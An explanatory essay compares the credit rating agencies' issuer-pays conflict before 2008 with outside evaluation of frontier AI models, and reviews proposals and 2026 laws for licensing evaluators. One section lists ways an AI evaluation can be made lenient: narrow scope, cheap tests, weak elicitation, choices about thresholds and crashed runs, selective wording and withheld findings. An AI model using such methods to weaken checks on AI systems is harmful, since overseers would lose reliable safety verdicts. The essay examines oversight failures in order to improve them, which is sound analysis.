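# Credit rating agencies and the issuer-pays conflict as a warning for AI auditing

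## Rating agencies, the 2008 crisis and the firms that test AI models

A credit rating agency is a company that judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt and publishes the judgement as a letter grade. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business worldwide, and since about 1970 they have earned most of their income from the borrowers they grade. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their top grade to thousands of securities built from American home loans. By early 2010, most of those sold in 2006 and 2007 had dropped to the grades that investors call junk, and many critics blamed the agencies' source of income.

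Frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They now let outside organizations test their models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The developer usually picks the tester, decides what it may see and sometimes pays it. Rating agencies and AI testers are both assessors, outside bodies that judge a firm or its product so that others can rely on the judgement. How far the failure of bond ratings is a warning for AI testing depends on why those ratings failed.

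### Bonds, grades and tranches

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell in pieces. The issuer, which may be a company, a government or an entity that a bank has set up to issue bonds, promises to pay investors interest and return their money on a fixed date. Investors want to know in advance how likely the issuer is to default, or miss a payment, but few have the time or documents to find out. Bradshaw explains in *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020) that the agencies do this work for them. Their analysts study the issuer's finances, industry and prospects and summarize their findings in a simple grade.

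S&P's grades run from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to the C grades. Moody's uses slightly different letters for the same steps. Grades down to BBB- count as investment grade, and everything below is junk. The historical expected loss was less than 0.05 percent on AAA investments and a little under 1 percent on BBB, according to Levin (2010), *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*. Levin chaired the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which spent more than a year investigating the causes of the crisis. Moody's held that a AAA security should survive the equivalent of the Great Depression, according to Bradshaw, who also notes that investors prefer stable grades to ones that move with each day's news. Agencies therefore change ratings slowly, and an early mistake can stand for some time.

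Rating an ordinary company's bond means judging one borrower, but a structured security depends on many. To create one, a bank buys a large number of loans, such as mortgages, pools them, and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides these claims into tranches, which all draw on the same pool. Each month the holders of the senior tranche are paid first, then the holders of the next tranche, and the junior tranche gets what is left. If some borrowers stop paying, the junior tranche takes the loss, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches beneath it have been wiped out.

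A pool of risky loans could therefore yield a AAA-rated security. The senior tranche looked safe because a great many borrowers would have to default together before it lost money. Banks then gathered lower-rated tranches, such as the BBB tranches of a hundred mortgage pools, into a new pool and divided that into tranches, some of which were again rated AAA. These second-round products are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. An investor who bought one held an indirect claim on thousands of mortgages and had little information about them beyond the rating.

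### How issuers came to pay

From 1909, credit rating agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors, an arrangement known as investor-pays. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the leading agencies switched to issuer-pays, in which the issuer of a security chooses the agency and pays for the rating. *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (Bush, 2022) sets out the usual reasons for the change.

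Bush first attributes the switch to issuer-pays to copying. Ratings are worth money only while they are scarce, and subscribers with photocopiers could pass an agency's book to people who had not paid. The agencies also complained that subscriptions no longer covered the staff they needed as bond markets grew larger and more complicated. Issuers had good reason to pay because investors offer a better price for a bond when they know more about it, and the fee is tiny compared with the sum raised. Bush reports that before 1970 ratings did no better than other measures of credit risk, since everyone worked from the same public documents. An agency hired by an issuer could also see that issuer's private figures. In her account, the change therefore had real benefits, making ratings free to the public and giving agencies more information to base them on.

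Government also created demand for ratings. Around 1930 some of the Federal Reserve banks began checking their own portfolios against credit ratings, and the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, started to treat bonds graded BBB or better more favourably. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of officially accepted agency, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO). Only NRSRO ratings counted when the SEC worked out how much capital a securities dealer had to hold. Moody's, S&P and Fitch were the first to get the status. The NRSRO category can't have caused the switch to issuer-pays, which had already happened, but it made the new arrangement very hard to leave.

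These rules changed what buyers wanted from a rating. A pension fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds needs the grade itself, whether or not it trusts the analysis. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011) concluded in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that such rules raised the demand for investment-grade ratings and put pressure on the agencies to issue them. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy, whom Bradshaw quotes, calls a rating a "regulatory license" because an issuer buys access to a market with it, and will keep buying ratings from agencies whose forecasts are poor.

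By 2011, issuers had paid for 99 percent of all outstanding NRSRO ratings, according to Bush. A few small agencies, including Egan-Jones, had continued to charge subscribers instead.

The issuer-pays model creates a conflict of interest because investors use the rating but the issuer buys it. An issuer who dislikes one agency's view can take the next deal to another. Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a view and then buying or publishing only the most favourable one. The agencies also collected their fee only if the security sold, as Lashinsky pointed out in *Credit agencies still have questions to answer* (2007), a *Fortune* column. When he raised the conflict with people in the debt business, they told him it had always worked that way.

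They had something of a point, because issuer-pays had run for three decades without a disaster on the scale of 2008. Bush reports that most commentators in those years thought the agencies balanced income against reputation quite well, and that SEC staff reached a similar view in 2003. A journalist whom Levin quotes wrote in 1995 that corporate treasurers ranked the agencies somewhere between a trip to the dentist and a tax audit, as something they could neither control nor escape. The payment model was not new in 2006, so something else had changed by then. Economists have tried to measure how much payment contributed, and their results are discussed later.

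### The boom and the downgrades

The products being rated had changed. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs from 2000 to 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash. The combined revenue of the three big agencies rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and Levin attributes most of the increase to complex products like these.

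Lenders were also making more subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with a high chance of default, and selling them on, so they kept the fee while someone else carried the risk. By 2006, subprime loans made up 13.5 percent of American mortgage lending, five times the level of 2001. Subprime and other risky loans together made up nearly half of all new mortgages, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The agencies estimated losses with statistical models, but they had almost no historical data on loans like these, and nobody had yet seen how the loans would perform when house prices fell.

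House prices peaked in 2006. Borrowers who had counted on refinancing could no longer do so, and by January 2007 nearly 10 percent of subprime loans were behind on payments. The agencies kept issuing ratings, and in the first week of July 2007 S&P rated more than 1,500 new mortgage securities, close to its previous monthly total. On 10 July Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities. S&P put 612 on watch for a downgrade the same day and cut 498 of them two days later. In October Moody's downgraded more than 270 CDO securities with an original value of $10 billion. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded or placed on watch over 6,300 subprime mortgage securities and over 1,900 CDO securities.

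In early 2007 the Swiss bank UBS asked both large agencies to rate a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1. The UBS banker would not cooperate with the analysts, and an S&P analyst wrote to colleagues that deals like this were "likely not to perform". Both agencies still rated the senior tranches AAA in April. Six months later they had cut most of the tranches to junk, and in 2008 the AAA-rated securities became worthless.

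Funds whose rules barred them from holding junk securities had to sell, but there were hardly any buyers left. Banks around the world held securities they could not price. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The Subcommittee's investigators thought the mass downgrades were, perhaps more than any other single event, the immediate trigger of the crisis. In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the trigger was the collapse of the housing bubble, and it spread the blame more widely, across regulators, lenders, heavily indebted banks and their boards. It also faulted large firms and investors for having "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk". The Commission's account is more believable, because a downgrade can start a panic only when the loans have gone bad and the holders have borrowed too much to absorb the loss.

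The best-known figures on the failure of the ratings come from the Subcommittee's report, which used data from BlackRock Solutions. They show, by type of loan and year of issue, the share of mortgage securities originally rated AAA that were rated below investment grade on 8 February 2010. "Alt-A" loans required little or no proof of income. "Option" loans let the borrower pay so little each month that the debt grew.

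| Loans in the pool | Issued 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 11% | 53% | 93% | 91% |
| Option, adjustable rate | 50% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| Alt-A, adjustable rate | 17% | 81% | 98% | 96% |
| Alt-A, fixed rate | 10% | 73% | 96% | 98% |
| Prime, adjustable rate | 9% | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| Prime, fixed rate | 3% | 39% | 81% | 92% |

The figures for 2006 and 2007 cover only subprime securities, though people often quote them as if they covered all AAA ratings or all mortgage securities of the period. They exclude ordinary corporate and government bonds, and the securities of 2004 held up far better than later ones under the same agencies and payment model. The figures also count changes of grade rather than losses, and a security can fall to junk and still repay much of what it owes. By February 2008 Moody's had downgraded *at least one tranche* in 94.2 percent of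 the subprime deals it rated in 2006, but this similar-looking figure is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how the AAA tranches in those deals had fared. Even with these limits, the table shows a terrible record for a grade that was supposed to mean near-certainty.

### The organizations that test AI models

An AI evaluator is an outside organization that tests a developer's models or safeguards. Its staff might give a model hacking tasks on a practice network and record how many it completes, or try to get it to help with a weapon after it has refused. An AI audit is broader because it checks a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. It covers the company's computer security and how its managers decide on releases, as well as the model.

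In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what an audit of frontier AI should be. They ask for deep access to non-public information, including training processes, internal records and interviews with staff, and they rank audits by four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies mostly on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. They report that most outside assessments today use public information and publicly available products. A developer that grants more access does so by private contract, and can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

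The field is small. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can finish unaided. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their users or developers. Transluce, another non-profit, builds tools for examining how models behave. AVERI, where Brundage works, is concerned mainly with how audits should be done. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund its tests, but it too needs developers to give it access to models before release. The field also includes commercial firms. Staff at two of them, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells audits and insurance for AI products, helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

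Few people outside the field had heard of these bodies until the autumn of 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes what changed that. Earlier in the year AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the websites of businesses and governments during tests of their hacking ability. The chief executives of leading AI companies then committed to evaluation by independent third parties. In September California's governor signed two laws on evaluators. One set standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other created a register. He also asked a group of experts whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. That month more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for their own trade. Nearly 30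 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

As AI audits drew attention, they also drew comparisons with credit ratings. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes of bond ratings, where bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. The two arrangements compare as follows.

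| | Rating agencies before 2008 | AI evaluators in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | An issuer and the security it wants to sell | A frontier developer, its models and its safeguards |
| Who chooses the assessor | The issuer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The issuer, often only if the security sold | Sometimes the developer, otherwise donors or taxpayers |
| Who relies on the verdict | Investors, and regulators whose rules refer to ratings | Customers, investors, insurers, lawmakers and the public |
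| How and when an error shows | Missed payments and downgrades, within months or years | An incident after release, at no predictable time, or nothing at all |

AI evaluation most resembles credit rating in how the assessor is chosen. The resemblance is weaker on payment, because several of the best-known evaluators rely on other sources of funding. The last row is the least reassuring for AI, because an evaluator could be too lenient for years before anyone could tell from its record. Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007 on a common scale, and anyone could later count how many had failed. Frontier developers release a handful of major models a year, and evaluators report on them in prose without a shared scale. A dangerous ability that a test missed may also go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

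People draw different conclusions from the comparison with rating agencies. Some hold that whoever pays the assessor influences the verdict, and that AI auditing will fail as credit ratings did unless the payment arrangements change. Others would keep private evaluators, even ones that developers hire, and rely on government licensing to keep them honest. Siegel-Singh argues that evaluators should be paid from a common pool funded by companies and governments, rather than directly by developers, a position Anthropic has endorsed. Still others think payment is a secondary problem, since an evaluator with too little access, or with no agreed standard to test against, can reach the wrong answer no matter who pays.

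## The view that whoever pays the assessor shapes the verdict

People who expect AI auditing to fail as credit ratings did usually start with what the agencies stood to lose by being strict. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), an essay in the online magazine *Transformer*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that before 2008, an agency that withheld a AAA rating lost the deal to a more compliant competitor, along with a share of a booming market. By his account, the penalty for an inaccurate rating came about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten the firm. He concludes that it would have made no sense for the agencies to behave differently.

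He expects the same of private AI evaluators, even government-licensed ones, since the rating agencies had government recognition too. They would check for the minimum that the rules require and compete on speed and cost. He doesn't think customers would insist on more. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because they might be inside during a fire, but a company buying an AI service may prefer a lightly checked product with better features, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Punishment is also weak in accounting, where the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000.

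Scholl argues from incentives and offers no measurements. He is least convincing on delay, because the securities began to fail within months of sale, and long before anyone fined the agencies, everyone could see they had been wrong. Still, some people inside the business agreed with him about the cause. Jerome Fons, who ran credit policy at Moody's until August 2007, testified that "a large part of the blame" lay with issuer-pays and rating shopping, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*.

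Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) make a broader version of this argument in *Outsider Oversight*, which compares proposals for auditing algorithms with long-established audits of factories, nursing homes, company accounts and much else. They distinguish first-party audits, in which a company checks its own products, from third-party audits, in which a supposedly independent body does so. They argue that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the company not only pays the auditor but also chooses it, decides what it may examine, and has to do little about the findings. In six of the ten third-party schemes they tabulate, including those for company accounts, children's products and organic food, the audited firm picks and pays the auditor, which must be officially accredited.

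Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws on evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears evaluators say of developers, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her remark is second-hand, and she didn't name any evaluator or any finding that one had withheld. It matters because these evaluators fear losing access as well as contracts. An evaluator funded by donations still needs the developer to grant access next time, so refusing the developer's money wouldn't remove the pressure.

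### Shopping, catering and familiarity

A client can get a favourable verdict by shopping for the most lenient assessor. An assessor may also soften its judgement to keep the client's business, which economists call catering. Familiarity can have the same effect when the assessor has worked with the client for so long that it no longer notices faults. Critics of issuer-pays often treat these as one problem, although they require very different amounts of dishonesty.

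Customers can shop for a lenient assessor without any assessor being dishonest. Raji and colleagues cite research on car inspections, which found that owners who can choose their inspector choose a lenient one. Owners are also less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Some stations may be stricter than others simply because their staff have different habits. As customers move to the more lenient stations, the average verdict becomes more lenient without any inspectors changing their standards. Customers don't have to lie either. At worst, they don't mention the station that failed their car.

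Catering can be dishonest, as when an analyst believes a security deserves BBB and publishes AAA. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. But many judgements allow more than one defensible answer, and an assessor can always pick the more favourable one without lying. Koivula and Tlaie argue that any of several pressures can weaken an AI evaluator's scrutiny without fraud, including dependence on one company's contracts, the hope of a job there, and shares that former employees of AI companies may hold but can't yet sell.

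Assessors seem to favour clients more when those clients could also buy other services from them. Raji and colleagues report that financial auditors did worse work for clients who had signalled that they might buy other services later. Emissions testing stations with more to sell to their customers passed more cars that broke the standard. But another study that Raji and colleagues cite found no such effect on the expert reports that companies commission when facing a takeover bid.

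Familiarity can bias an assessor without any dishonesty, because the assessor believes its own verdict. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Another study that Raji and colleagues cite found that credit rating teams judged less accurately when they dealt with the client in person. Rotating assessors would limit familiarity, but a new auditor doesn't know the business, and studies of compulsory rotation have had mixed results. Embedded evaluators face the same trade-off. They can learn far more about a developer's systems than a visitor could, but they would also spend every day with the people they are judging, even if they were paid from public funds.

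### How honest assessors can produce a biased verdict

*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models how shopping for ratings can inflate them even when no agency cheats. Each agency gives an unbiased forecast of a security's value, so its errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The issuer sees the forecasts before it sells the security and may publish only the highest. Investors then see a forecast that is, on average, above the true value.

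Suppose an AI model deserves a safety score of 60 out of 100, and each evaluator reports 60 plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two in three reports fall between 50 and 70. A developer that hires one evaluator and always publishes the result will publish 60 on average. If it hires two and publishes the higher score, the published score will be too low only when both evaluators err downwards, which happens one time in four.

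On average, the higher of two such scores exceeds the truth by 1/√π, or 0.564, standard deviations. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 0.846 for the highest of three. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the average bias is therefore about 5.6 points with two evaluators and 8.5 with three.

| Standard deviation of each evaluator's error | One evaluator | Best of two | Best of three | Best of five |
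|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 points | 0 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| 20 points | 0 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 23.3 |

The effect on whether a model passes can be larger than these averages suggest. If the model needs 70 to pass, a single evaluator with a standard deviation of 10 will wrongly pass it about 16 percent of the time. That chance rises to 29 percent if the developer needs a pass from only one of two evaluators, and to 40 percent if it needs a pass from only one of three.

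The calculation assumes that evaluators' errors are independent and that readers don't know how many evaluators the developer asked. Neither assumption may hold. Evaluators who use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores will differ less. If the correlation between two evaluators' errors is 0.75, the bias from picking the better score falls by half, to 2.8 points. Readers who knew that the developer had asked three evaluators could subtract 8.5 points and get an unbiased estimate. A rule forcing developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would therefore remove much of the advantage of shopping, even if developers still paid the evaluators.

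The model also offers an explanation for why issuer-pays ran for decades before the disaster. Skreta and Veldkamp explain in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that issuers gain from shopping for ratings only when agencies disagree. Agencies reach nearly the same forecast for a simple bond, and the issuer does better to publish all the forecasts because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. As securities get more complicated, the forecasts spread out, and beyond some point the issuer gains more by hiding the low ones. Issuers then have a reason to design even more complicated securities, which give them a wider range of ratings to choose from. Complexity also encourages catering, because an analyst who must make many judgement calls has more room to please the client.

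Skreta and Veldkamp note that complex CDOs defaulted much more often than simple corporate bonds with the same rating. This fits their account, but an honest mistake made by every agency could also explain it. They accept that independent mistakes would have pushed some ratings up and others down, while a shared one, such as underestimating how many homeowners would default together, would have raised them all. They think error, pressure and ratings shopping probably all played some part. Their model therefore shows how an arrangement that looked harmless could become harmful when the products changed, but not how much of the ratings inflation it caused.

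AI systems are harder to judge than mortgage bonds, and they are getting harder. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Results vary for more reasons when the test covers a full system instead of a model on its own, and for more still when several AI agents work together. AI evaluation is therefore moving towards the bottom row of the table. A developer can benefit even with one evaluator, because running five tests and publishing only the most reassuring result produces the same kind of bias.

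### Where leniency can enter an AI evaluation

Catering and familiarity are harder to quantify because they work through many small decisions. If a developer hires an evaluator to test whether a new model can break into a company's computer network, the report could be much too favorable even if every sentence in it is true.

Before an audit begins, the contract between the company and its auditor sets the scope. It may cover the chatbot that the public will use but leave out a version that can run for hours with its own tools. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, helped frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues think this compromised the auditors' independence.

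The evaluator then chooses its tests. A practice network with old, well-documented flaws is cheap to set up, while a realistic copy of a company's defences might take months. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that evaluations can miss abilities that are difficult to assess or too expensive to verify. An evaluator with a tight budget has good reason to choose the cheap test, and the developer has no reason to object.

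How hard the evaluator tries is just as important. Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, can mean rewriting the instructions, supplying better tools or trying again. If the model can break into a certain machine on 10 percent of attempts, an evaluator who tries once will probably see it fail, while one who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Gipiškis and colleagues add that training a model to refuse dangerous requests may hide its abilities. An evaluator can get round this by asking the developer for a version that doesn't refuse, but it could also decide not to ask.

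Suppose the model breaks in on 12 of 100 attempts. Whether that counts as dangerous depends on a threshold, which may come from the developer's own policy or which the evaluator may choose after seeing the results. Suppose also that on ten of the other 88 attempts, the model got most of the way before the test software crashed. The success rate is 12 percent if the evaluator counts those runs as failures, 13 percent if it leaves them out, and 22 percent if it counts them as successes. If the threshold is 20 percent, the verdict depends on how the evaluator counts the crashed runs.

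A company that controls how an evaluation's results reach the public can choose the more comfortable wording, even if the evaluator doesn't. "We did not find that the model can reliably break into corporate networks" and "the model broke in at least 12 times during four days of testing" could both describe the same evaluation, but only the second would worry a customer. When HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit, it handled all public communication of the findings and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read them. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

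Timing can also help the developer. An evaluator may receive an early version of the model, and Gipiškis and colleagues note that late changes in training can introduce weaknesses that tests on earlier versions would miss. Advance notice lets people prepare. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. A critical report that arrives after the model has gone on sale can't affect the decision to release it.

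Finally, some findings never appear in the report. The evaluator may tell the developer about a weakness only in private, perhaps because its contract leaves no choice. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A person who knew of past dealings between the two sides told Reuters that the facts needed to judge a risk can also be trade secrets.

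Any of these decisions can have an honest explanation, so leniency is very hard to prove from a single report. In the September 2026 letter, researchers and evaluators ask for full editorial control and for as much access as the developer's own safety staff have. Editorial control would help with the wording and with unpublished findings, and better access would help with the scope. But the evaluator, who may be hoping for another contract, would still decide how many times to try, where to set a threshold and what to do with a crashed run.

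### What the view predicts

If verdicts depend on who chooses and pays the assessor, assessors should judge the same product more kindly when the assessed firm hires them than when someone else does. The difference should be larger for products that are hard to judge and for clients that can offer a lot of future business. Strict assessors should lose clients to lenient ones. Having a third party choose and pay the assessors should make verdicts harsher and more accurate, even if the assessors and their training stay the same. Scholl separately objects that assigning evaluators at random would remove their incentive to compete on better tests.

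The three routes should also produce different evidence. If shopping is the main problem, clients' unpublished verdicts should be worse than their published ones, and a firm that must publish every verdict should gain nothing by consulting several assessors. Under catering, even a firm that consults only one assessor will get a softened verdict. Leniency from familiarity should grow with the length of the relationship and persist even when the state pays the assessor.

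The view would be weaker if agencies paid by investors turned out to have rated the same mortgage securities just as generously, which would point to a shared mistake about house prices. It would also be weaker if assessors regularly gave harsh verdicts on the clients who pay them and still kept those clients, because their reputation for strictness is worth more to them than any one fee. In AI, a telling counterexample would be an evaluator that publishes damaging findings about a developer's model and is then invited to test the next one.

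## The view that licensed private evaluators can be kept honest

Supporters of licensing accept that an evaluator has reason to please the developer that pays it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Scholl doubts that a government licence would change this, but Freedman expects evaluators to do honest work if they can lose their licences for careless work.

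### A market for regulation

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea behind these licences in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since updated. They believe governments acting alone can't match the speed and complexity of AI, so they want to create a market for regulation that attracts private money and talent.

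Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would decide what result it wants, such as a limit on how often an AI system may cause a certain kind of accident. It would then license private regulators that could show how they would achieve that result. Every developer would have to hire one of them, but could choose which. The regulator would set detailed requirements, inspect its clients and penalize those that fell short. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark distinguish this from self-regulation, in which the company sets its own goals. They don't claim that such markets would work in all circumstances.

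Fathom published its own version in June 2025 and called the licensed evaluators independent verification organizations, or IVOs. As Scholl describes the scheme, joining is voluntary and gives developers partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO can refuse to certify a client, but it can't impose the smaller penalties that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could. Scholl objects that an IVO would lose a paying customer by using its only sanction.

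The case for competition rests on how fast AI changes. Fathom, which accepts money from philanthropists but not from companies, argues that a law with a fixed testing method would soon fall behind the science, while competing IVOs could keep improving their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law. Suppose a careful evaluation takes six weeks, and one IVO builds tools that cut this to two. Developers would switch to it to release their models sooner, and its rivals would have to improve or lose clients.

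But another IVO could also finish in two weeks by skipping two-thirds of the tests. Its clients would save just as much time, and some might prefer it. Competition rewards better testing only if someone outside the transaction can tell these two IVOs apart and punish the careless one. Hadfield, Clark and Fathom all give that job to government, so their schemes depend on how well government can do it.

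### What the laws and bills require

Legislators have adopted this idea only in part. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

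These auditors will mainly check whether a developer has done what it promised. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers publish their safety procedures. A company that makes modest promises could keep all of them and still release a dangerous model.

California's two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who may carry out an assessment. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may charge the firm it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to use an IVO, but those that do may benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is much weaker legal protection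 than Fathom's original scheme offered.

When deciding whether to suspend an IVO, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and doubts about competence. The list doesn't include harm from a model the IVO had approved. California has therefore adopted licensing without government-set outcomes, which Hadfield and Clark treat as the main difference between their proposal and self-regulation.

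AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the controls that a firm needs to comply with state law on AI. From January 2029 these auditors must register with the state, and they can be removed for misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that an early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the signed law only forbids them to seek or accept one while the audit is under way. The auditor must tell the client what it couldn't examine, but nobody has to publish the report.

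The federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is closer to what Hadfield and Clark proposed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Freedman told CNBC that Fathom helped draft the language. The bill would require annual compliance audits much like those in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether their safeguards are good enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

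The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to soften the findings first. If the safeguards on a model it had verified proved inadequate, the department would have to revoke the IVO's licence unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This provision is clever because it makes reporting problems the best way for an IVO to protect its business. It might also lead IVOs to write very long reports that list every conceivable weakness.

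| | Status in October 2026 | Independence | Payment | Who chooses | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start January 2028 | No financial interest on either side | Allowed if not tied to results | The developer | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Law; IVO criteria due by January 2028 | IVO free of the firm's control | Market rate, not tied to results | The firm, if it wants an assessment | No duty to publish findings |
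| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from January 2029 | No interest likely to impair judgement | "Reasonable compensation" allowed | No rule beyond registration | No duty to publish findings |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | Bill in committee | No financial interest on either side | Allowed if not tied to results | The developer | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessments | Bill in committee | IVO must show independence from the AI industry | Left to later regulations | The developer, among licensed IVOs | Summary and redacted report |
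| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Encourages an "independent" evaluator | Unsettled | The company | Unsettled |

The FRONTIER Act may not pass. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Representative Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a vote that month. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 315 among the state laws the bill aims to override, so if it passes, the Illinois audits may never begin.

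California may soon go further. The expert group the governor appointed is due to report in November 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the group will consider embedded evaluators and advise on whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit.

The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to let qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, and to run their own tests as well. They find these evaluators themselves, and the code doesn't set up a system for licensing them. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

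The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the least demanding. The one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding", encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But CNBC reports that the industry has not yet decided who should fund these evaluators, what access they should have and whom they should report to.

Under all of these measures, the developer still chooses its evaluator. Several ban fees that depend on the result, which addresses a real fault of the old ratings business. But if an evaluator charges a fixed $5 million a year and could keep the client for ten years, the ban protects only the first year's fee. The developer could still respond to an unfavorable result by hiring another evaluator, and the first would lose the remaining $45 million.

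Developers seem content with this approach. Anthropic backed both California bills in August 2026, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. OpenAI's head of global affairs said he had told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that the company supports the section on IVOs. This support is weak evidence for the approach, because a company with excellent safeguards and one hoping for a lenient assessor would both like a law that lets them choose their assessor.

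### The rating agencies were licensed too

Scholl's objection is serious because government recognition failed to keep the rating agencies honest. If Partnoy is right that issuers buy ratings as a "regulatory license", that recognition may even have made the agencies worse.

Under a rule that American bank regulators adopted in 2001, a bank with $100 million of mortgage securities needed to hold about $1.6 million of capital against them if they were rated AAA, and $8 million if they were rated BBB. A bank that privately thought the securities deserved BBB could still prefer to buy them with a AAA rating, because it could use the other $6.4 million elsewhere. It would pay slightly more for them, so the issuer would gladly pay the agency for the AAA rating even if it fooled no one.

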